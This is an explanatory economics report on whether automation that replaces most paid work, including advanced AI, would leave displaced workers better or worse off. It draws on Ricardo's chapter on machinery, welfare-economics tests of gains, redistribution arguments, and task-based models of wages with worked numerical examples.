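# Whether Automation That Removes Most Work Would Leave Displaced Workers Better or Worse Off

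## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do for pay. It usually lets an economy produce more with the same number of workers, or as much with fewer, and average incomes have risen greatly alongside it over the past two centuries. But some groups of workers have lost their trades to it, in some cases permanently. Economists have disagreed since the early nineteenth century about whether workers as a class gain from automation. Artificial intelligence (AI) has sharpened the disagreement because some of its developers, and some economists who study it, expect it to take over most of the work people now do for a living. If it did, total output would probably rise while many people's earning power fell. Whether displaced workers were better off would then depend on who received the extra income.

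### A checkout and a country

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and keeps one employee to watch over them. To use invented figures, suppose each cashier costs the shop $30,000 a year, the kiosks together cost $40,000 a year to lease and repair, and the remaining employee earns the old wage. The shop's annual checkout costs fall from $120,000 to $70,000, and it sells as many groceries as before.

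The $50,000 saved each year goes to the owner if prices stay the same, or to customers if competition pushes prices down. The kiosk maker gains business, and the three workers lose $90,000 a year between them. If they soon find other work at similar pay, the country has the same groceries plus whatever they now produce, and it is easy to call the change a gain. If they find nothing, they lose more in wages than the kiosks save. The shop will install the kiosks either way, because it keeps the saving and others bear the loss.

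The American economy showed a mild version of this in the second quarter of 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that output grew 1.7 percent on 0.3 percent more hours of work, while pay after inflation was flat or slightly down and company profit margins reached a record. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributed the productivity gain to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, not to AI. Hours still rose that quarter, whereas in the harder case a country's output doubles while its paid work falls by half, or by nine-tenths.

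### Terms

Augmentation is the use of machines or software to make a worker more productive at tasks the worker still does. One tool can both automate and augment. Spreadsheets took over arithmetic that bookkeepers used to do, and they let financial analysts do far more analysis. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, quotes, reckons that about a million bookkeeping jobs went and a million and a half analyst jobs came. (Whether the bookkeepers became the analysts is another matter, and the count is silent on it.)

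A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because a person is no longer needed to do the work. The official American definition is broader. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts employees aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. This includes workers whose factory moved abroad as well as those replaced by robots. The report gives a total of 7.4 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025, but does not show how many lost their jobs to machines.

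The labour share is the fraction of national income that pays for work. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land, software and firms. Models of AI's effects often start the American labour share at about 60 percent. The government series that Roytburg cites was 52.8 percent in mid-2026, its lowest since it began in 1947. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, uses 57 percent in a model of tax revenue (ITIF 2026). The figures differ largely because they cover different parts of the economy and because statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay. Any of them can be used to track a change, as long as the same one is used throughout.

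A transfer is money or goods that the state moves from some people to others without buying anything in return. Severance pay is not a transfer, because the employer pays it under terms it has agreed to or chosen, and the amount does not depend on what the rest of the country gains. *Oracle Signals More AI-Led Layoffs After 21,000 Job Cuts* (Puri, 2026) reports that the software company cut 21,000 jobs as it brought in AI and spent $1.84 billion on restructuring. Any part of that sum that went to the workers who left was severance pay.

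The last term is the no-AI path, meaning the incomes people would have had over the same years without the technology. It is a more demanding baseline than today's income. The economist Alex Tabarrok sets out the arithmetic in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). He supposes that without AI the economy grows 2 percent a year and labour gets 60 percent of it. An economy that starts at 100 then reaches about 122 after ten years, and labour's part rises from 60 to 73. If AI lifts growth to 5 percent, the economy reaches 163, and a labour share of 45 percent is enough to give workers the same 73. If the share dropped to 40 percent, workers would receive 65, a gain over the 60 they started with but a loss compared with the 73 on the no-AI path. These figures are for workers in total, and Tabarrok grants that whole occupations could lose heavily while the total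 held up.

### Some jobs gone, or nearly all of them

The rest of this report depends on distinguishing two cases. In the first, automation displaces some workers and other jobs exist for them, though perhaps worse ones or in another town. American farming is the standard example. According to George, mechanisation removed jobs amounting to about a third of US employment in the early twentieth century, farm output nearly tripled, and the workers went into factories, offices and hospitals. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to follow the same pattern. He told a New York audience that it "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, and he thinks adjusting may prove a harder problem than unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Of the American workers who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years, 66 percent had work again by January 2026.

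In the other case, demand for nearly all human work falls permanently. The economist Anton Korinek thinks this could happen if developers build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do virtually all paid human work. Tawil quotes him as saying that labour would then become "optional for the economy".

George replies that such forecasts commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of supposing that an economy has a fixed amount of work. When something gets cheaper, people find new things to want, and somebody has to make them. This is a good answer to anyone who infers permanent unemployment from the loss of some jobs. It is a much weaker answer to Korinek, because if machines can also do the new tasks more cheaply than people, new wants create more work for machines. Farm workers in 1920 could move to factories because no machine could yet do most of the work that factories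 and offices needed.

If the demand for human work falls permanently, the official unemployment rate would miss part of the resulting unemployment, since it counts only people who are looking for a job. In a survey summarised by the newsletter Nonrival (2026), economists, AI company staff and forecasters expect the share of Americans in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050 if AI advances quickly. They attribute about half of that drop, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

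The fall in work could instead come as free time. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), Tabarrok points out that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week for everybody amount to roughly the same number of hours. He told Fortune (2026) that less work could also mean a longer childhood, a longer retirement or more holidays. There is a precedent in American working hours, which fell by about 40 percent between 1870 and today, from nearly 3,000 a year to about 1,800, without a rise in unemployment (though the 15-hour week that John Maynard Keynes forecast has not arrived). But unemployment and a shorter week are equivalent only in hours. Hourly pay rose enormously over that period, and a three-day week at a falling hourly wage would differ from the one Tabarrok has in mind.

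The remaining possibility is falling pay, which can happen with everyone still at work. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that the average earnings of Britain's handloom weavers fell from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, as factory owners began to install power looms. In real terms their pay more than halved. Over the same years the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000, because there was little other work in Lancashire. A generation earlier, when machines took over spinning, many spinners had moved into weaving, which cheap yarn had made lucrative. The weavers had no similar trade to move into. Strictly, they belong to the case where other jobs exist, because British wages did turn upward, probably in the 1830s, and workers shared more widely in prosperity after about 1850, but this came too late to help a weaver who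 was forty in 1815.

### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

In a speech to the House of Commons in 1819, David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, said that machines did not reduce the demand for workers. He retracted this in 1821, in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter begins with his old view. Suppose a machine lets stocking-makers produce four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. On that view, some workers lose their jobs, but the capital that paid them still exists, and its owner, wanting a profit from it, will hire them to make something else. Wages hold, goods get cheaper, and every class gains.

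Ricardo now wrote that he had been wrong to assume that when a country's net income grows, its gross income must grow too. Net income here means profits and rents, while gross income is the whole product, from which wages are paid. To show that net income can grow without gross income growing, he imagined a capitalist with £20,000, part of it in buildings and tools and the rest in food and other necessities for his workers. One year the capitalist has half his men build a machine.

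| | Before the machine | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for paying workers | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Yearly output of food and necessaries | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist keeps the same wealth and profit after introducing the machine, and he is better off if it lowers the price of what he buys. The fund that pays workers shrinks by £7,500, and the people that money supported lose their jobs. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

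Ricardo's earlier example treats wages as coming out of a stock of food set aside in advance, which economists no longer do, and output falls in it, whereas people expect AI to raise output. A shorter example later in the chapter is more relevant today. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them, fed to horses, would bring in a bigger crop. When he buys the horses, output rises and the demand for labour falls, unless the extra income is large enough to employ the men as well as the horses, or the men find work in manufacturing or as servants. In a private letter of the same year, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor."

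He opposed discouraging machinery. He argued that inventions come gradually and mostly affect how new savings are invested, rather than pulling existing capital out of wages. Cheaper goods also make saving easier, and those savings then employ people. If a country discouraged machinery, he argued, capital would go abroad and create no demand for labour at home.

Scholars differ on what changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think it was probably the plight of the weavers. They point to the weavers' protests of 1818 and 1819, the violence at Peterloo in Manchester, where the authorities broke up a large reform meeting, and the evidence of poverty that Ricardo met on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. They acknowledge that nobody has found a decisive moment. Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, instead traced the change through Ricardo's reading, letters and conversations. The *Editor's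 Intro to Principles of Political Economy* recounts that Ricardo read John Barton's pamphlet on the harm machinery did to labour in 1817 and was not persuaded. In 1820, after Peterloo, he was still writing to his follower J. R. McCulloch that machinery never reduced the demand for labour. That autumn he made notes on a book by his friend Thomas Malthus and asked himself the question about horses. At about this time a dinner guest named Mallet also raised an objection, and Ricardo later told him it had made him think again. By March 1821 Malthus knew that Ricardo had changed his view. These dates favour Sraffa's account, as does the chapter itself, which argues from an invented capitalist and does not mention weavers. The distress in Lancashire may still be why Ricardo kept returning to the subject. McCulloch, whom Ricardo had only just persuaded of the old view, was appalled.

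### The disagreement now

Tawil sorts current views on AI and jobs into three camps, which disagree about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs will appear. The "alarmed", including Korinek and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. They assume that AI will keep improving, that employers will adopt it quickly, and that too little new work will appear to make up for the loss. The "patient" include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as well as Daron Acemoglu, who also wrote on the weavers. They expect AI to take more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably, because it makes unpredictable errors and firms reorganise slowly, and they think workers will shift towards supervising AI and doing what it cannot. The "excited" think cheaper production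 will create more work for people than it removes. Some of them, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, think markets will do this unaided, while others, such as the economist David Autor, think it is possible if governments and firms use AI well.

Several of these people have a financial interest in the answer. Lichtenberg notes that Andreessen's firm has invested billions in AI, and one could be equally suspicious when the head of an AI company forecasts that his product will be powerful enough to replace half of entry-level office staff. Studies of the jobs lost so far do not settle the question, since most find small effects and all of them describe models that developers have since replaced. The camps also do not match the two cases neatly. Most of the alarmed are talking about office work over ten years, which would leave builders, cooks and therapists in their jobs for a while,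 and some of the patient take no position on the longer run. All three camps are arguing about how much work will be left, and none of their positions settles whether the people displaced would end up richer or poorer.

Judging whether displaced workers would be better or worse off requires a test of what counts as a gain, an estimate of how automation affects output and wages, and an account of who receives the income that does not go to wages. The judgment must also include what these workers lose, both in pay and in the other things a job gives them. The size of the transfer needed to make up for the loss follows from this comparison, as does the choice among taxes, help through the transition, shorter hours, and income that does not depend on having a job.

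## Deciding what counts as a gain

A hypothetical country of 100 people produces 100 units of a single good each year. Ninety of them are workers, who share 60 units, and ten are owners, who share 40. Income is always split equally within each group. In case A, automation doubles output, but workers' total income falls to 20 units and owners get 180. In case B, automation raises output only to 105 units, of which workers get 40 and owners 65.

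| | Before | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 105 |
| Income of the 90 workers | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Income of the 10 owners | 40 | 180 | 65 |
| Income per worker | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Income per owner | 4 | 18 | 6.5 |

Case A is a crude picture of an economy where most paid work has gone. Case B is closer to what Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. Whether either case counts as a gain depends on the test used.

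### The tests

Measured by total output, both cases are gains, and case A is an enormous one. This test counts a unit of goods the same whoever receives it, which is still a value judgement. The British economist John Hicks pointed out in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939) that adding up different people's gains and losses requires giving each person a weight, and that equal weights are only one possible choice.

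In the 1930s many economists went further and stopped adding up different people's satisfaction. Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), recounts how Lionel Robbins persuaded them that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's had no scientific basis. They were left with the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Neither case passes this test, because 90 people lose. Going back to the old economy would also fail, because the owners would lose, so the test cannot rank the two situations. It also ignores how people divide a gain. If workers in case A kept their 60 and owners took 140, the change would pass, with each owner's income rising from 4 to 14 and each worker's unchanged.

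In 1939, Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor tried to extend the Pareto idea with the compensation test, which counts a change as a gain if the winners could make up the losers' losses and still be ahead. As Allan Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor had in mind Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. Kaldor saw whether the landowners should actually get the money as a political question. Both of the invented cases pass the test, since owners gain 140 and workers lose 40 in case A, and owners gain 25 and workers lose 20 in case B.

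Some money is lost in compensating workers, since people change what they do to avoid a tax and somebody has to collect it. In case A, owners could give up as much as 3.5 units for every unit that reached workers (140 divided by 40) without ending up worse off than they started. In case B they could give up only 1.25. Suppose the state loses a third of what it collects, so that owners give up 1.5 units for each unit workers receive. Fully compensating workers would then leave the owners in case A with 120, three times what they started with, and the owners in case B with 35, which is less than their original 40. Hicks told economists to withhold approval from a reform until they had also considered the effects of the compensation, and he expected many reforms with small gains to fail this test.

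In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the compensation test can approve both a change and its reversal. If a change increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another, the winners may be able to compensate the losers, but the winners from reversing it may be able to do the same. Automation could have this effect if it made software abundant while drawing land or electricity away from other uses. The contradiction cannot arise when there is only one good, as here. To avoid it in other cases, Paul Samuelson proposed comparing every distribution that people could reach before the change with every one they could reach after it, and calling the change a gain only if the new possibilities lie wholly beyond the old. Feldman, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, finds all the compensation tests "fundamentally disappointing" for a theorist, though policy analysts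 use them anyway.

Sen's answer to Robbins was to let comparisons between people back in. Nobody has much trouble accepting, he says, that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Rough comparisons like this are often enough to reach a judgement, and a social welfare function puts them to work by adding up everyone's wellbeing under a stated rule. A common rule takes a person's wellbeing to be the natural logarithm (ln) of their income, so that a given percentage rise counts the same for rich and poor. A little extra income in case A is then worth 81 times as much to a worker as to an owner, because the owner has 81 times the income. The change in total wellbeing is:

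- Case A: 90 × ln(20/60) + 10 × ln(180/40) = −83.8
- Case B: 90 × ln(40/60) + 10 × ln(65/40) = −31.6

By this rule, both cases are losses. Case A is as bad as cutting everyone's original income by 57 percent, and case B is as bad as cutting it by 27 percent. If owners compensate workers in full and no money is lost in the transfer, both become gains, of 12.5 in case A and 1.2 in case B.

Under the logarithmic rule, a change can also count as a gain even if it leaves workers poorer. In case A, a transfer of 32 units brings total wellbeing back to its starting level while workers are still 8 units short, because the owners' gains cover the difference. A stricter judge, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, could look only at the worst-off group and would count neither change as a gain until workers have more than 60. Income may also be the wrong thing to measure. Sen prefers to ask what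 people are able to do with their lives. He distrusts reported satisfaction because people who are deprived for long enough adjust their desires to fit their circumstances, so a displaced worker who has given up hope of a job may report being content.

### Today's income or the no-AI path

The calculations so far compare new incomes with old ones. If the change takes ten years, output on Tabarrok's no-AI path would have reached 122, with about 73 going to workers and 49 to owners. Compared with that path, Case B, at 105, is a loss even in total output, and no transfer could leave both groups as well off as they would have been without AI. Case A still passes, but workers are 53 short instead of 40, and owners could give up about 2.5 units for each unit workers receive, down from 3.5.

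People can look up today's incomes, but they have to estimate what workers' incomes would have been without AI, and they will argue about the estimate. For a change that happens within a year or two, the two baselines differ little. Over a decade or more, the no-AI baseline is better for judging what automation did to workers, because using today's incomes credits automation with growth that would have happened without it.

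A more generous baseline gives workers a fixed share of output. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares this with the cheaper aim of keeping workers at their old consumption. In its model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of those who build it, and the government taxes the builders to pay the replaced workers. The tax rate needed to keep replaced workers at their pre-AI consumption rises at first, then falls if the transition lasts long enough, because the payment shrinks relative to the builders' growing wages. The rate needed to keep their share of output constant continues to rise as AI improves. In case A, keeping workers' share at 60 percent would give them 120 units and require a transfer of 100, while restoring their old income would require only 40. The extra 60 is a share of the gains from automation. Workers may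 have a good claim to it, but that claim needs a different argument from the one for making up a loss.

### Compensation as missing insurance

Economists usually treat compensating displaced workers as a matter of fairness that reduces efficiency. Korinek and Stiglitz dispute this in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). They begin with an imaginary world in which people can insure themselves against anything, including the arrival of a new technology. People can buy this insurance before they know whether they will be workers or innovators, a position philosophers call the veil of ignorance.

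Someone who entered the invented country at random would have a 90% chance of being a worker. If their wellbeing follows the logarithmic rule, that gamble is worth as much to them as a guaranteed income of 0.80 before automation but only 0.34 after case A, even though average income has doubled from 1 to 2. They would gladly sign a contract beforehand under which the winners paid the losers. This is the reasoning behind Korinek and Stiglitz's first observation, that with perfect insurance of this kind, technological progress would make everyone better off and everyone would support it.

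Korinek and Stiglitz base their claim about efficiency on the missing insurance contract. An economy is inefficient when people fail to make a trade that would have benefited everyone involved, and this insurance is such a trade. In their view, a transfer from winners to losers after the event moves the economy closer to what a complete set of markets would have produced. They say that people who oppose such transfers on free-market grounds have not understood how an ideal free market would work.

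Nobody sells the policy, for good reasons. Workers, or perhaps their ancestors, would have had to buy it before AI looked likely. But by the time anyone could describe AI well enough to write a contract about it, its probability was no longer negligible and the premium would have been high. The natural sellers are the innovators, who know more than the buyers about what is coming. An innovator who had signed away all the gains would also have little reason to innovate, so even an ideal policy would probably not cover the whole loss.

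Hicks described the "hard-boiled" position that losers deserve nothing because they should have allowed for the risk, and he thought it was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as inventions. Korinek and Stiglitz have a strong reply, that workers could not have bought insurance against a machine nobody had yet imagined. A weaver in 1806, for example, could not have insured his trade, though he could perhaps have saved a little more.

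The insurance argument has a different weakness: it justifies far more than compensation. People who did not know whether they would be workers would insure against being one, and full insurance would give everyone 2 units in case A. It would also have evened out incomes before any machine arrived. Anyone who wants to make up for losses from automation but leave other inequalities alone needs a narrower version, in which people already know they are workers and insure only against losses from the machine. That version supports compensation, but it does not guarantee that everyone gains, because workers would have to pay a premium.

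### What redistribution can reach

Without the insurance, whether both groups gain depends on what society can do afterwards. Korinek and Stiglitz plot the wellbeing of entrepreneurs on the horizontal axis and that of workers on the vertical axis. A curve, the utility-possibility frontier, shows the highest wellbeing workers can reach for each level of entrepreneurs' wellbeing. Society starts at a point on the old curve. If laws and taxes stay the same after the innovation, society moves right and down to a point on a new curve, where entrepreneurs are better off and workers are worse off. Any point both above and to the right of the start is a Pareto improvement.

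If redistribution costs nothing and markets otherwise work well, the whole curve moves outward and some of it always lies in that favourable corner. In case A the favourable stretch is long, running from 60 for workers and 140 for owners to 160 for workers and 40 for owners. In case B it runs only from 60 and 45 to 65 and 40. Korinek and Stiglitz's second observation is that everyone would then support the technology, provided that the transfers actually happen. If the transfers do not happen, they consider it rational for workers to resist, as the Luddites did when they opposed textile machinery. (Whether the winners would agree to pay is another question.)

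The third observation is that when redistribution is costly, there may be no transfer that makes everyone better off. Each step away from the market outcome wastes something, so the new curve bends inward and may pass below the starting point, as it does in case B when a delivered unit costs 1.5. Korinek and Stiglitz hesitate to call a technological change an innovation in that case. Whether someone would approve of it depends on how much weight they give to inequality. Korinek and Stiglitz do not rule this situation out, but they think it is less likely than opponents of redistribution suppose. Besides taxes, governments can change patent law, competition policy and public education, which all affect who gains, and a combination of changes may reach points that no single tax could.

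The first three observations assume that the economy works properly. Korinek and Stiglitz's fourth observation is that where markets are imperfect, the curve can move inward even if redistribution costs nothing, so that a better technology makes it impossible to keep everyone as well off as before. Their example is farming in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Better methods drove down crop prices and farm incomes, and farmers who wanted to move to the cities could not borrow the money to do so. They also stopped buying manufactured goods, so city workers suffered as well. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

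*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes a slower version of the same problem. In its model, experts who can automate more of their work hire fewer novices, who then learn from less skilled people, and the economy's knowledge grows more slowly. Novices would pay the best experts to take them on, but they can't borrow against their future earnings to do so, and wages can't fall below zero. If people care enough about the future, the slower growth outweighs the immediate gain from better automation, leaving the country worse off.

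The fifth observation is that competitive markets may not choose the best technologies to invent. Under ideal conditions they use existing technology efficiently, but no similar theorem covers invention, because an inventor's profit can differ widely from the benefit to society. Korinek and Stiglitz cite high-frequency trading as an innovation that may leave everybody worse off. They doubt that this observation applies to most AI, and they do not claim that the fourth does.

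Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) are more worried in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, firms that replace workers with AI also reduce demand for their industry's products. Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI can do the job for 80. The worker spends half their income on the industry's products and, after being laid off, recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from other jobs or benefits. Each layoff therefore saves a firm 20 and costs the industry 35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that makes the layoff bears only 3.5 of that loss, so it goes ahead. When AI is equally easy to install for every task, all ten firms replace all their workers, and each loses 35 in sales for every 20 it saves, which leaves both workers and owners worse off. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole loss.

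The example depends on AI being only slightly cheaper than people. If AI cost 30 instead of 80, each layoff would save 70 and still lose 35 in sales, so owners would gain from automating, though competition would still push firms to automate faster than was good for them as a group. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and report that the problem remains. But spending that one industry loses may go to another, so a model of a single industry cannot show that a whole country would end up poorer.

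### Objections to the tests

The usual complaint against the compensation test is that workers cannot live on compensation nobody pays. Hicks knew this and wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", but he did not think payment was always due, because he saw no generally acceptable principle for deciding who should have what. He wanted to separate the question of whether a change produces enough to compensate everyone who loses from the question of whether the winners should pay. This separation is useful, but it means that passing the test is no evidence that displaced workers are better off. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the possibility of compensation does not by itself raise social welfare. The test does show whether a remedy exists and how much waste it could involve and still work, which is why estimates of the transfer needed matter so much.

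The objection to the strict Pareto test is that it would block nearly everything. Hicks observed that any reform changes some price, which hurts buyers if the price rises and sellers if it falls. Even an invention that raised all wages would ruin the inventor's competitors. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore apply the test to broad groups and rely on the social safety net to help individuals who have bad luck.

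But broad groups can hide losses among displaced workers. The 20 units that workers receive in case A might mean that 30 workers kept their old pay and 60 have nothing. If owners then hand over 40 units and the state divides them equally among all 90 workers, the group is back to 60 and the test is satisfied. But each displaced worker has 0.44 units, a third less than before, while each worker who kept a job has 1.11. The groups have to be narrow enough to separate displaced workers from those who kept their jobs.

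One objection to compensating displaced workers is that nobody compensated farmhands or hand spinners for each new machine, and their descendants are far richer than they were. Paying for every loss would have been expensive, and if each invention hurts a different few people and slightly benefits everyone else, most people gain over a lifetime. This is a good argument when losses are small and scattered and the losers can find other work. It is much weaker for the handloom weavers, whose losses were large and concentrated and who had few alternatives.

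Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the industrial revolution may have benefited workers eventually, but they attribute this partly to public education, which innovators had reason to support because they needed skilled workers. Innovators may no longer have that reason once machines are smart enough. The argument from averages would also fail if most work disappeared permanently, because someone who lives by selling their labour would suffer one very large loss and might have no later wage gains to offset it.

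## Estimating what automation does to output and wages

The figures in case A, where output doubled and workers' share of it fell from 60 percent to 10, are made up. Economists who want realistic ones need a model of how people and machines divide work. The model has to forecast both output and the labour share, because workers' earnings depend on both, as Tabarrok's arithmetic showed.

### Dividing jobs into tasks

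Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the company's economic model, uses a nurse as its example. Software may take over charting vital signs or ordering supplies, and it may help her draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient.

For each task, a firm compares the cost of using a person with the cost of using a machine and picks the cheaper option. Suppose a paralegal earns $30 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, so each review costs $15. If software can do a review for $5, the firm switches and saves $10 per review, while paralegals lose $15 in wages. If the software costs $14, the firm still switches and paralegals still lose $15, but the firm saves only $1.

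This displacement pushes wages down, but two other effects push them up. Cheaper contracts leave customers with more money, and they spend some of it on things that only people can make or do. Automation may also come with new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017.

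Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks will always replace the work lost to automation. They break work down into much smaller units, such as recalling a fact or reading a facial expression, and argue that new jobs only recombine these units. For example, writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before. A machine that could do all the units could therefore do the new job too.

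### How the tasks combine

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, M the amount of work that goes into each of those tasks, and H the amount that goes into each task only people can do. A simple version of Korinek and Suh's function is then:

Output = [ a × M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × H^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

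The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to the others, its relative use rises by about σ percent. Spending shifts towards tasks that get cheaper if σ is above 1, and towards tasks that stay expensive if σ is below 1, in which case the tasks complement each other. For example, a hospital that can get unlimited paperwork done for free still needs people to bathe patients, and it ends up spending most of its budget on those workers.

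Economists' estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, a figure that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. At 0.5 the formula becomes a harmonic mean, a kind of average that gives more weight to low numbers. If half the tasks get 160 units of work and the other half get 40, output is 64, below the ordinary average of 100, because the tasks that get less work are bottlenecks.

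An example with invented numbers shows how this affects wages. Suppose a country has 20 workers and machines that can do the work of 80 people. As in Korinek and Suh's basic model, a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do. The number of machines stays fixed while the share of tasks they can do rises.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Work on each machine task | Work on each human task | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
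|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 33 | 50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 133 | 50 | 80 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 114 | 67 | 94 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 20% |

As automation rises from 40 to 60 percent of tasks, the labour share falls but output grows faster, so wages rise. Beyond that, workers crowd into the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do, and each worker adds less to output. At 80 percent, machines still can't do a fifth of the tasks, but that is too few to keep workers scarce, and some have to compete with machines directly. Output is a quarter higher than at 60 percent, but the wage is about 60 percent lower. Korinek and Suh show that whenever the amount of capital is fixed, wages first rise with automation and then fall.

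### What decides whether the average wage rises

The amount of capital would grow, because machines that can do more tasks earn more, and investors build more of them. In the example, when machines can do 70 percent of tasks, raising their number from 80 to about 100 brings the wage back to its peak of 2.56. With 200 machines, the wage would be 4.66. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

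Korinek and colleagues estimate the effect on wages with an approximate rule. The percentage change in the average wage, compared with the no-AI path, is the share of work done with AI times the gain on that work, minus two-thirds of the percentage rise in the rental price of capital. Two-thirds is the capital share divided by the labour share, 40 over 60. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI does 12 percent of work and cuts the cost of that work by a little over a third, which alone would raise the average wage by about 5.5 percent. But investors can't build machines fast enough to meet the demand, so the rental price rises by 4.6 percent and the wage gain shrinks to about 2 percent.

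If people could always build more machines at the old price, the cost of renting a machine would not rise and the whole gain would go to wages. Korinek and colleagues credit Caselli and Manning with the general result that better technology can't lower the average wage when the return to capital is fixed. This is the strongest theoretical reason for optimism about wages in the long run. But the result covers only the average, so wages could still fall for some groups of workers. It also holds only if the return to capital settles back to its old level, which may not happen if machines can do nearly everything.

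Automation is most likely to lower wages when it saves little. The paralegals lost $15 a review whether the software saved $10 or $1, but a saving of $1 leaves hardly anything to spend on other people's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula implies that in the middle scenario, the average wage rises if the capital stock grows by at least 1.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. If the gain on each task were half as large, the capital stock would have to grow by about 3.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume 3 percent, so the average wage would fall slightly.

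Korinek and colleagues also work out a bad combination of their assumptions. AI spreads as far and saves as much per task as in the middle scenario, but it replaces the worker in 90 percent of its uses, creates no new tasks, and arrives when capital is hard to add. Output in 2030 is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but total labour income is lower by 4.3 percent of no-AI output, so the owners of capital gain more than the whole increase in output. This resembles case B, and it uses only settings within the range they consider reasonable.

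Other models predict better outcomes for workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital in an ageing economy, and finds that better AI raises wages unless it can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from machines that could do only some of what workers do. In a task model, workers become easier to replace overall as machines take on more tasks, so an estimate based on industrial robots may not hold for AGI.

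### When machines can do everything

In the invented country, once machines can do every task, output is the number of machines plus the number of workers. The wage is 1 whether there are 80 machines or 8,000. Adding machines no longer raises the wage, because no task is left that only a person can do.

Korinek and Suh's four scenarios depend on whether and how fast the economy reaches this point. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do keeps rising.

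In the business-as-usual scenario, the difficulty of human tasks has no upper limit, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages both keep rising, at about the pace of the past century in rich countries. In the two AGI scenarios, human tasks have a maximum difficulty, on the reasoning that the brain's computing power is finite. Machines reach that maximum within 20 years in one scenario and within 5 in the other, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. Output grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

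In the fourth scenario, a sudden wave of automation, perhaps of office work, leaves many tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse, then rise with output once enough investment has made workers scarce again. Displaced workers could spend years on very low pay before wages recover, and those near retirement might never see the recovery. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that even under business as usual, wages may fall if automation goes too fast.

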